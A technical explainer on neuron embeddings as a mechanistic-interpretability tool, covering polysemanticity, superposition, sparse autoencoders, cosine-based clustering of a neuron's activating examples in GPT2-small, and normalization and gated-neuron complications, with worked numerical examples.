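# Neuron Embeddings Built from a Model's Own Activations and Weights, Compared with Interpretations That Use External Structure

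## Why one neuron can have several behaviours

A neuron embedding is a vector that represents an input as one particular neuron of a neural network receives it. Foote (2024) proposed it in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* as a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does through the workings of its parts. It addresses the problem that a single neuron often responds strongly to inputs with nothing obvious in common. To say what such a neuron does, a researcher has to sort those inputs into groups, using either the network's own activations and weights or external structure such as human labels or a second model. Either way, the groups may be ones the network uses, or the sorting method may have created them.

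### What a neuron computes

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. A neuron is one hidden unit of a layer: it takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and applies a fixed function to the total. The neurons at issue sit in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a kind of layer common to image classifiers and language models. If the incoming numbers form a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, and the neuron has weights $w$ and a constant $b$, called the bias, then

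$$z = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b, \qquad a = f(z).$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $z$ the pre-activation, $f$ the activation function and $a$ the neuron's activation. ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive pre-activations and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and bias are fixed after training, so the neuron's activation changes between inputs only when the hidden state does.

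A neuron can have several behaviours because it sums its weighted inputs, and different inputs can give the same sum. Take a neuron with weights (1, 3, −1) and no bias. The hidden state (2, 0, 1) gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and the hidden state (0, 1, 2) gives 0 + 3 − 2 = 1. The activation is the same, but the positive contribution comes from the first entry in the first case and from the second entry in the second. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the activation alone.

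Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block and then an MLP block read from this vector and add to it. The attention block moves information between tokens. The hidden state of an MLP neuron is therefore the residual stream at one token, usually after a rescaling step called layer normalization. The model multiplies the neuron's activation by a fixed output vector and adds the product to the stream.

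Many recent models, Llama, OLMo and Gemma among them, use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two input weight vectors where the older design has one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined twelve such models, ten of which use a version called SwiGLU. Leaving out biases, its formula is

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot h)\,\times\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot h),$$

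where each dot stands for a weighted sum like the one above, and Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for small negative totals. The first factor works as a gate: when it is near zero, the neuron is nearly silent whatever the second sum comes to. When the gate is open, the second sum sets the sign. A gated neuron can therefore add its output vector on some inputs and subtract it on others, and researchers sometimes treat the two signs, or "poles", as separate things to explain. In many neurons, Gerstner and Schütze found, the two input weight vectors are nearly perpendicular and yet seem to stand for the same concept, as if the neuron checked for it twice.

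### Reading a neuron from its examples

The usual way to interpret a neuron is to run the model over a large corpus, called the probing dataset, and keep the passages on which the neuron activates most strongly, called its dataset examples. A person, or now often a language model, then looks for a pattern in them.

Interpreting a neuron from the passages that activate it works well if they share one pattern. If they show several, the reader has to work out how many there are, which passage belongs to which, and what each one is, all at once. Adding examples does not necessarily help. Foote points out that weaker activations, which a full account of the neuron needs, tend to bring in a wider range of behaviours. The strongest examples from a single corpus can also appear to share a pattern that does not hold in other corpora, which is called the interpretability illusion.

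The mix of topics a neuron responds to can be misleading. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds the same thing to the residual stream in both cases, even though one prompt looks like computer security and the other like scripture. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

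### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to only one. A well-known polysemantic neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Polysemantic neurons are hard to distinguish from "faceted" ones, which activate for different things with a shared meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language-model neurons, contrasts a faceted neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons with a polysemantic one that fires for dice and poetry, but notes that "shared meaning" is, for now, subjective. A neuron may also fire on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money, where the topics differ but the word is the same. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies such shared word forms as a confound that earlier work on polysemanticity had not examined.

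The leading explanation of polysemanticity has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. (A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network tracks.) Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In one experiment, they trained a network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones as directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

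When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. Directions that are not at right angles interfere with each other, so the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of its neighbours. Rare features seldom occur together, so this interference does little harm. High-dimensional spaces reduce it further, because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. With more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in more than one feature.

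Elhage and colleagues offered superposition as one explanation of polysemantic neurons, but said it was unclear how far their toy results carried over to real networks. A neuron might also be polysemantic because the network represents features along directions that span several neurons, even when it has fewer features than neurons. Another possible cause is chance during training. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough room to give every feature its own direction. Random starting weights can place several features closest to the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there. A list of the different things a neuron responds to therefore does not show which of these causes is responsible.

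In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire offers a more radical alternative. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most apparent polysemanticity is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends during training from one thing to a neighbouring thing, then to a neighbour of that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. These rough figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one calls a single job.

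Why one neuron can have several behaviours is an open question. At Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the view that neurons are polysemantic because of superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. The answer matters for sorting a neuron's inputs. If unrelated features happen to share the neuron, the inputs should probably fall into well-separated groups. If the behaviours are offshoots of one original function, the groups would blend into each other, and the boundaries would partly depend on who drew them.

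### Embeddings, distances and clusters

An embedding is a vector that represents an object, such as a word, a picture or a passage of text, and whose position carries information about that object. The classic example is word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". A hidden state is also an embedding. It represents one token in its context, and the model computes it as part of its normal processing. Developers also train separate embedding models solely to turn texts into vectors.

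Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way. For vectors $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

the sum of the products of their entries divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have similarity 1, since one is a stretched copy of the other. (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have similarity 0, and opposite vectors have −1. Cosine distance is one minus this number. It ignores length, so two inputs can count as close even if one drives a neuron much harder than the other.

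Clustering groups objects by the distances between them, without predefined labels. One simple method starts with each object in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups until no two are closer than a chosen limit. A smaller limit produces more, smaller groups. To cluster a neuron's dataset examples, each example is first turned into a vector. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes this as a basic test for polysemanticity, using the residual stream just before the MLP as the vector. Several clusters with distinct meanings suggest that the neuron is polysemantic, while a single clear cluster is evidence that it is monosemantic.

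### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If neurons are mixed because the network has folded many features into few dimensions, one remedy is to unfold them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an added network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a much longer vector of feature activations,

$$f = g\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right),$$

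in which $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the two $b$ vectors are learned and $g$ is traditionally ReLU. A second learned step turns $f$ back into an approximation of $x$. Training typically penalizes both the error of this approximation and the total size of the entries in $f$, so that only a few features are active on any input. The hope is that each feature will then have one meaning.

A transcoder has a wide, sparse middle layer like an SAE's, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE approximates only the activations at one point in the model. Both require extra training.

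### Why researchers still study single neurons

SAEs became popular largely because the field had come to regard neurons as uninterpretable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested part of that belief, that explaining a behaviour takes far more neurons than SAE features. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They scored each unit by how much it contributed to that preference, kept the highest-scoring units as a "circuit", and held the rest at their average values. If the circuit is good, the preference survives this, but disappears when the circuit's own units are held at their average values instead.

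With two changes of method, Arora and colleagues found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features. First, they used the activations of the hidden units as the "neurons", where earlier comparisons had used the output vector of the MLP layer. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Then they replaced the standard way of scoring units with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear around the input in question. With both changes, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about two hundred came close to a perfect score on both tests.

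The finding removes one reason for preferring SAEs to neurons. Neurons also need no training, and they introduce no approximation error because they are the model's actual parts. But the finding does not show that neurons are monosemantic, because the benchmark consists of four kinds of templated sentence, and a neuron that matters for verb agreement may do something quite different in other text.

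*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons have one mode of operation or one that dominates, though some are genuinely polysemantic. It also reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token to a few specialized "expert" MLPs, raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 models need per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is a lot to read for one token.

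Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't count neurons that do different things on different inputs, but the dataset examples for such a neuron will still be a mixture that somebody has to sort.

### Internal and external structure

Sorting can use internal or external structure. Internal structure is anything taken from the studied model, such as its activations, weights or gradients (the rates at which its output changes as some internal quantity changes). A neuron embedding is internal because it is built from the hidden state and the neuron's weights, which the model already uses to compute the activation. External structure is anything brought from outside the model, such as concept labels, another model's embeddings, or descriptions written by a language model. Foote argues that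 staying with internal representations reduces the risk of adding structure that does not reflect the model's computation.

Arora and colleagues used external structure in a second experiment, on the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They first used attribution scores, which are internal, to pick out 257 neurons. A language model had written a description of each neuron, and the researchers chose 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", to match categories from an earlier study of a different model. They then tested the groups inside the model by scaling each group's activations up or down, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state".

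## How a neuron embedding is computed

A neuron embedding is the list of terms that a neuron adds up to get its pre-activation, one for each entry of the hidden state. For a neuron with input weights $w$ that receives the hidden state $h$, Foote defines it as

$$e = h \odot w, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad e_i = h_i w_i,$$

where $\odot$ stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The embedding has as many entries as the hidden state, and the same input has a different embedding for every neuron in the layer. Adding up the entries gives the pre-activation without its bias:

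$$\sum_i e_i = w\cdot h = z - b.$$

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product to measure how much each unit in one layer contributes to a unit in the next. This product also matches a standard method for measuring each input's contribution to an output, which multiplies the input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Here that gradient is $w$. Arora and colleagues show that, for a linear function, these contributions add up exactly to the output.

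Foote values the definition for its generality as well as for reducing the risk of adding outside structure. It needs only a hidden state and a weight vector, so it applies to any MLP neuron, whether the network processes text or images and whatever the rest of its architecture. Foote's intuition is that the weights represent what the neuron is "looking for" and the embedding represents what it found.

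Foote's argument that the embedding stays internal to the model needs a qualification, because the model forms the products $h_i w_i$ but uses only their sum afterwards. Later layers receive the neuron's activation, not the entries of $e$. Two inputs with very different embeddings but the same pre-activation therefore have the same effect through this neuron. The embedding describes how an activation was produced, and whether the rest of the network processes the two inputs differently depends on other neurons.

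### A worked example

Take a neuron with weights $w = (3, 3, 0.1)$ and two inputs whose hidden states are $h_a = (2, 0, 5)$ and $h_b = (0, 2, 5)$. The weighted sums are 6 + 0 + 0.5 and 0 + 6 + 0.5, which both come to 6.5. The hidden states have a cosine similarity of 25/29, or about 0.86, so they look much alike. The neuron embeddings are

$$e_a = (6, 0, 0.5), \qquad e_b = (0, 6, 0.5),$$

and their cosine similarity is 0.25/36.25, or about 0.007. They are almost at right angles.

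The weights have nearly removed the third entry. It is the largest number in both hidden states and the only one they share, so it accounts for all of their similarity. But its weight is 0.1, so it supplies only 0.5 of the 6.5. The first input drives the neuron mainly through its first entry and the second through its second entry, and the embeddings preserve this difference.

Weighting can also give dissimilar inputs similar embeddings. A third hidden state, $h_c = (2, 0, -5)$, has a cosine of −0.72 with $h_a$, but its embedding, (6, 0, −0.5), has a cosine of 0.99 with $e_a$. The two inputs differ only in the third component, where the neuron's weight is small.

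Real models contain entries like the third one. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each entry contributes to the cosine similarity of randomly chosen tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 entries supplied about 97% of the average similarity. In two layers of XLNet, a single entry supplied more than 99%. They then set entries to zero one at a time and found that those dominating the cosine similarity did not dominate the model's predictions. A comparison of plain hidden states can therefore rest largely on a few entries that matter little to what the model does. Multiplying by $w$ corrects this for a neuron whose weights on those entries are small, but not for one with ordinary weights on them.

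### What the cosine of two embeddings measures

Foote compares embeddings by cosine distance. Writing out the cosine for two embeddings of the same neuron shows what the comparison depends on. Each product $e_{a,i}\,e_{b,i}$ contains the weight $w_i$ twice, so

$$\cos(e_a, e_b) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\, h_{a,i}\, h_{b,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\, h_{a,i}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\, h_{b,i}^2}}.$$

This is the cosine of the hidden states with coordinate $i$ weighted by $w_i^2$. In the example, the first weight is 30 times the third, so the first coordinate counts 900 times as much as the third. A coordinate with zero weight has no effect. If all the weights had the same absolute size, the formula would reduce to the ordinary cosine of the hidden states, so the benefit of multiplying by the weights depends on how uneven they are. In GPT2-small they seem to be uneven enough to matter, since Foote got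 tighter and better-separated clusters with the weights than without them.

Squaring also cancels the signs of the weights, so a coordinate that suppresses the neuron counts as much as one that excites it. This follows from the formula and is not a finding of Foote's paper. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 1, −1) and no bias has a pre-activation of 1 for both of the hidden states (4, 0, 3) and (0, 4, 3). The embeddings are (4, 0, −3) and (0, 4, −3), and their cosine similarity is 9/25, or 0.36. All of that similarity comes from the third coordinate, which suppressed the neuron for both inputs, because no coordinate excited it for both.

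The effect grows when the excitation is spread over more entries. If each input excites the neuron through four separate entries of 1 instead of a single entry of 4, the pre-activation is still 1, but the cosine rises to 9/13, or about 0.69. A clustering method could then group the two inputs because they inhibit the neuron in the same way. Such a group may reflect a real regularity, since the neuron fires despite a particular source of inhibition, but most readers would not interpret a group of activating examples that way. Setting the negative entries to zero before comparing would avoid this, but the embeddings would no longer add up to the pre-activation.

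*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) points out that scaling coordinates by different amounts changes the cosine, and that some training objectives leave these scales arbitrary, which makes the resulting similarities arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts this result but attributes the problem to the training objectives, and argues that requiring embeddings to have unit length removes the arbitrariness.

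Multiplying by $w$ is also a stretch, but the model's training has fixed its size. It even removes an arbitrary choice. Suppose someone doubled every value in one coordinate of the hidden state and halved the neuron's weight for it. The neuron would compute exactly what it did before. The cosines of the hidden states would change, while the products $h_i w_i$, and so the neuron embeddings, would stay the same. (Rotating the coordinates is another matter, and does change them.)

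### Normalization and the bias

The definition takes $h$ to be the representation "immediately before" the MLP layer. In most transformers that phrase is ambiguous, because layer normalization stands between the residual stream and the MLP. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the operation for GPT-2 as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta,$$

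where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries of $x$, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. The neuron's weights multiply the result of this operation. If a researcher multiplies them by the raw residual stream, the entries no longer add up to the pre-activation. In its *further comments*, the documentation of TransformerLens, the code library Foote used, describes this as an easy mistake to make, though a tolerable approximation.

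A neuron embedding computed from the normalized vector still depends on how the model's computation is written. By default, TransformerLens rewrites the computation in an equivalent form when it loads a model, moving $\gamma$ into the neuron's weights and $\beta$ into the bias. Moving $\beta$ removes the constant vector $\beta\odot w$ from every embedding, while moving $\gamma$ changes nothing because the product is the same whichever factor contains it.

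In the worked example, suppose the 5 in the third entry came from $\beta$. Moving $\beta$ into the bias changes the hidden states to (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) and raises the bias by 0.5, so the neuron still computes 6.5. The plain hidden states are now at right angles too, so there is nothing left for the weights to remove.

The library's procedure also subtracts the mean of a neuron's weights from each weight. This leaves the pre-activation unchanged, because the entries of a centred hidden state sum to zero, but it changes the embedding. For example, a normalized hidden state of (1, −1) and weights of (3, 1) give the embedding (3, −1), which sums to 2. Subtracting the mean weight of 2 gives weights of (1, −1) and the embedding (1, 1), which also sums to 2. The second entry now excites the neuron instead of suppressing it, although the model's behaviour is the same. Even a representation built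 only from internal quantities can therefore depend on how the model's weights are expressed, and two sets of neuron embeddings are comparable only if their makers treated normalization in the same way.

Once $\beta$ is removed, dividing by $\sigma$ does not affect cosine similarity, because it scales all the entries for one input by the same factor and cosine similarity ignores length. This division is usually the most troublesome step; Baroni and colleagues note that it is the only one that cannot be absorbed into neighbouring weights, because $\sigma$ differs from input to input.

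The embedding omits the neuron's bias because it is the same for every input and so carries no information about how inputs differ. Including it would make the embeddings of different inputs more similar. If the neuron in the worked example had a bias of −6 and the embeddings included it as a fourth entry, their cosine similarity would rise from 0.007 to 0.50. Without the bias, however, an embedding cannot show how close the neuron was to not activating. Entries that add up to 6.5 produce a pre-activation of 6.5 in a model without biases, such as OLMo, but only 0.5 in a neuron with a bias of −6.

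### Distance from the origin

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, and transformer hidden states tend to lie far from it on the same side. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the representations of each token type in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, then compared the averages' distance from their common centre with that centre's distance from the origin. In GPT-2, the ratio of the first distance to the second was about 0.8 in the early and middle layers and fell to 0.3 in the last layer. Such vectors have high cosine similarity whatever they represent, so researchers often subtract the overall mean before comparing them.

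Foote's definition does not include centring. Adding it would be simple, and the entries would then add up to the difference between the neuron's pre-activation and its average. The weights would still be needed, however. If one subtracts the mean of the three hidden states $h_a$, $h_b$ and $h_c$ from each, the cosine of $h_a$ and $h_b$ is still 0.70, and that of $h_a$ and $h_c$ is −0.91. Centring removes only what is constant across inputs, so the third entry still varies, and only the weights indicate that this variation has little to do with the neuron.

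### Gated neurons and single tokens

A gated neuron has two input weight vectors, so computing $h \odot w$ requires choosing one of them. Each gives an embedding whose entries add up to one of the neuron's two weighted sums. Gerstner and Schütze found that the two vectors are nearly perpendicular in many neurons, so the two embeddings may group inputs differently. Gerstner and Schütze also note that reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output vector leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. This reversal doesn't affect the cosine between embeddings, because the cosine doesn't depend on the signs of the weights.

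The credit-sharing view suggests a way to combine the two vectors. Swish multiplies its input by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1, and the RelP method of Arora and colleagues treats that factor as a constant for the input in question. The activation is then $s\,(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot h)(w_{\text{in}}\cdot h)$, and multiplying the hidden state by the gradient gives

$$s\left[(w_{\text{in}}\cdot h)\,(h\odot w_{\text{gate}}) + (w_{\text{gate}}\cdot h)\,(h\odot w_{\text{in}})\right].$$

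The entries of this vector add up to twice the activation, because the product is counted in full once for each of its two factors. Arora and colleagues therefore divide by two. For example, ignoring $s$, let $h = (1, 2)$, $w_{\text{gate}} = (2, 0)$ and $w_{\text{in}} = (1, 1)$. The weighted sums are 2 and 3, and their product is 6. The expression in brackets gives (8, 4). Half of that is (4, 2), which adds up to 6. Arora and colleagues use the rule to score units in a circuit. Using it as a neuron embedding would extend Foote's definition and make it less simple. The mix of the two weight vectors changes with the input, so the cosine would no longer be a comparison under one fixed set of weights.

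A text passage has a hidden state for every token, and Foote uses only the one at the token where the neuron activates most strongly. In a model like GPT-2, attention can move information into that hidden state from earlier tokens but not from later ones. If a neuron fires across a whole phrase, its peak may fall on different words in two otherwise similar passages, and their embeddings may differ for that reason alone. Foote suggests combining the embeddings of several tokens, perhaps in proportion to the activation on each. Because all of them share the same $w$, this would be equivalent to averaging the hidden states first and multiplying by $w$ once.

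### A vector for an input and a vector for a neuron

Other researchers use "neuron embedding" to mean a single vector that represents a whole neuron. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, learn such vectors for image classifiers. They collect the images that activate each neuron most strongly and find pairs of neurons that share images. They then train the vectors so that these pairs have large inner products and randomly chosen pairs have small ones, which places neurons that respond to the same images close together. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) likewise gives each component of a model one vector. Users can search for components by the cosine similarity between these vectors and a concept's vector.

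A single vector per neuron is convenient for mapping a network, but it represents all of a neuron's behaviours with one position. Park and colleagues place a polysemantic neuron between the concepts it responds to. Foote's embeddings give the same neuron one point for each input, so separate behaviours can form separate groups. In the worked example, the average of $e_a$ and $e_b$ is (3, 3, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each and doesn't describe either behaviour.

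### Finding similar behaviours in other neurons

Foote also uses the embeddings to look for one neuron's behaviours in other neurons. After clustering a neuron's dataset examples, Foote represents each cluster by the embedding of its central example. A nearest-neighbour search then finds the closest of these embeddings from other neurons. In Foote's online interface for GPT2-small, each cluster links to the similar clusters found this way.

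The search compares single behaviours, which can match even when the neurons as a whole do not. For example, a second neuron with weights (3, −3, 0.1) has a weight vector almost perpendicular to that of the neuron in the worked example, (3, 3, 0.1). But both neurons have the embedding (6, 0, 0.5) on $h_a$, because their weights differ only for an entry that is zero in $h_a$. They behave differently on $h_b$, where the second neuron's weighted sum is −5.5 and its output, with a ReLU and no bias, is zero. A search that starts from the cluster around $h_a$ can find the match, while a comparison of the weight vectors would miss it.

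When two different neurons are compared, the signs of the weights no longer cancel. Each term of the comparison contains the product of two different weights, so an entry that excites one neuron and suppresses the other counts against a match. The comparison also assumes that entry $i$ means the same thing to both neurons. This is true within a layer. It is reasonable but not certain across the layers of a transformer, because every MLP reads from the same residual stream but the model may use a given entry differently at different depths. In a network without a residual stream, each layer has its own set of units, so there would be no basis for searching across layers. Foote does not report how often the matches are right, and each match is based on one example per cluster.

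Researchers can also match neurons by their activations. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) runs the same inputs through two separately trained models and correlates the activations of each neuron in one with those of each neuron in the other. It keeps the pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match. The models don't need to share coordinates, so this method works between models, where a search on neuron embeddings would not. But it compares all of a neuron's activations at once, so two neurons that share only one of several behaviours may correlate too weakly to be paired.

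## Separating a neuron's behaviours by clustering

If a neuron embedding captures what activated the neuron, inputs that activated it for the same reason should have embeddings that point in the same direction. Foote uses this idea to sort the dataset examples of the MLP neurons in GPT2-small, a 12-layer language model. Each neuron's examples are grouped into "feature clusters", each meant to hold the examples of one behaviour.

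### Collecting the examples

Foote ran 10,000 passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web text, through the model. For each neuron, Foote kept the passages on which the activation reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum. The maximum comes from Neuroscope, an online catalogue of neuron activations on a much larger dataset. A neuron whose maximum comes from a rare kind of text may therefore have few or no qualifying passages among the 10,000.

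The procedure keeps up to 100 passages per neuron. It takes the first that qualify rather than the strongest, because Foote wanted to capture the variety of behaviours that occur below the maximum. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on legal text but only 8 on recipes, so the cut-off is 7.5. If more than 100 legal passages exceed 8, the strongest 100 passages will include no recipes, while the first 100 will include both kinds, roughly in proportion to how often each occurs.

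The embedding comes from the passage's key token, the one on which the neuron fires most strongly. The published diagrams also show the next five tokens, but only as context for the reader. The whole process took a few hours on one GPU.

### How the merging works

Foote computes the cosine distance between every pair of a neuron's examples, which makes 4,950 pairs for a neuron with 100 examples. Hierarchical agglomerative clustering then joins the closest clusters one pair at a time. Once clusters contain several examples, the method needs a rule, called the linkage, for measuring the distance between them. Foote does not name the rule, but the heights in the diagrams are average distances between the members of two clusters, which suggests average linkage.

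Take five examples with these distances:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.78 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0 |

A and B are closest, so they join first, at 0.10. The new cluster's distance to C is 0.40, and its distance to D is the average of 0.48 and 0.56, or 0.52. C and D are now the closest pair, so they join next, at 0.20. The four distances between the two pairs (0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.56) average 0.46, so the pairs join at that height. E joins last, at 0.78, its average distance from the other four.

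A dendrogram is a tree diagram of these joins. The examples are its leaves, and the height of each branch point is the distance at which two clusters joined. The height of the lowest branch point connecting two examples indicates how alike they are. The left-to-right order of the examples means little, because the two sides of any branch can be swapped. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the clusters. Foote cuts at 0.5, which here leaves A, B, C and D together and E alone. A cut at 0.4 would give three clusters.

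The tree simplifies the distances. B and D are 0.56 apart, which is more than the threshold, but they end up in the same cluster because the average distance between B's pair and D's pair is only 0.46. Complete linkage, which uses the largest distance instead of the average, would keep the two pairs apart at a threshold of 0.5, and the five examples would then seem to show three behaviours instead of two.

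### Two neurons in GPT2-small

The main case study is a neuron in layer 7 whose examples fall into six clusters. Foote reports that each cluster corresponds to a distinct behaviour, and that examples expressing the same idea in different words fall in the same cluster. Two of the clusters concern numbers of events and are close together in the tree.

The first examples to join, near the bottom of the tree, are very similar passages with the same key token. Part of this grouping may reflect the token rather than the neuron's behaviour, because the hidden state at a token carries information about the token itself. But the token can't fully explain the grouping for this neuron, since the larger clusters include different wordings.

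Foote reports that sets of related but distinct behaviours are quite common in GPT2-small, and suggests a link with feature splitting, where one feature in a smaller SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Related clusters also fit Cammarata's idea that a neuron extends during training from one thing to its neighbours. A tree with both close and distant clusters is not enough to tell whether that idea or superposition is the right explanation.

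The other case study is a neuron with one common behaviour and one rare one. Examples of the first outnumber those of the second by almost 50 to 1, and Foote argues that a reader would naturally take the neuron for monosemantic. This is plausible because, if the rare behaviour accounts for 2% of a neuron's strong activations, ten randomly chosen examples have about an 18% chance of including it ($1 - 0.98^{10}$). With 100 examples the chance is 87%, but few people would read that many after the first 20 had all shown the same thing. Clustering puts the similar examples into a single group, which makes the different ones easy to see.

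However, the evidence for the rare behaviour is only about two passages, because the procedure keeps at most 100 examples and the ratio is almost 50 to 1. These may show a real second behaviour or just be a coincidence, and finding out would take more passages like them. A behaviour this rare would also be absent from the 100 examples 13% of the time, and clustering would then miss it.

### The comparison with plain hidden states

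One could also cluster the hidden states at the key tokens directly, without multiplying by the neuron's weights. Foote did this for all neurons in GPT2-small and compared the median distances:

| Vectors clustered | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hidden states | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Neuron embeddings | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The neuron embeddings form tighter clusters that are further apart. Foote infers that these clusters should contain fewer errors and reports finding this "anecdotally", especially with a simpler and faster clustering algorithm.

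The clustering procedure itself produces part of the pattern in these numbers. Average linkage with a threshold of 0.5 joins clusters only if they are less than 0.5 apart on average, so the average distance will end up below 0.5 within clusters and above 0.5 between them, whatever the vectors. The evidence is therefore the difference between the two rows.

A stricter threshold for one kind of vector does not fully explain that difference. In the five-example matrix, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the average distance within clusters from 0.36 to 0.15, but it also reduces the average distance between clusters from 0.78 to 0.67. In Foote's comparison the two distances moved in opposite directions, so multiplying by the weights seems to make the examples fall into clearer groups.

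Clearer groups aren't necessarily more correct, though, because each kind of vector is scored using distances in its own space. Suppose we set every entry except the largest in each vector to zero. Two examples with their largest entry in the same position would be at distance 0, and any others at distance 1. This representation would score better than both rows in the table, even though it discards nearly everything about the input.

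Multiplying by uneven weights is a much milder step in the same direction, since fewer entries then determine the cosine. Some of the improvement might appear with any uneven weights, not only the neuron's own. A simple control would be to multiply the hidden states by the weights of another randomly chosen neuron and see whether the clusters tighten as much. Foote reports neither this control nor how many examples changed clusters. If the weights only drew each example closer to its existing group, both distances would have improved without changing the interpretation of the neuron.

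An experiment by Bağcı and colleagues shows that a score can favour clusters from the space it is computed in. Their method also clusters products of weights and activations, and they compared it with two variants that cluster a vision model's raw activations. As the researchers expected, the variants did better on a coherence score based on the model's own representation, because their clusters came from that representation. But they did worse when vision-language models judged the images, and much worse when tested on how well a description of one concept predicts a unit's activation. The variants also differ from the method in how they turn clusters into units, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying by the weights.

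### A test outside the embedding space

Foote's comparison lacks a test that uses neither set of distances. For example, people who had not seen the clusters could sort a neuron's examples by hand, and one could count how often each method agreed with them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested whether a language model acting as judge could tell a neuron's clusters apart. They took 50 random neurons from layer 22 of the model Gemma 3 4B. In each trial, the judge saw the ten strongest examples from each of two clusters of the same neuron, then had to decide which cluster a new example belonged to. One set of clusters came from applying k-means, an algorithm that needs the number of clusters in advance (here 16), to the activations of other neurons in the layer. With these clusters, the judge was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 50% for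 guessing.
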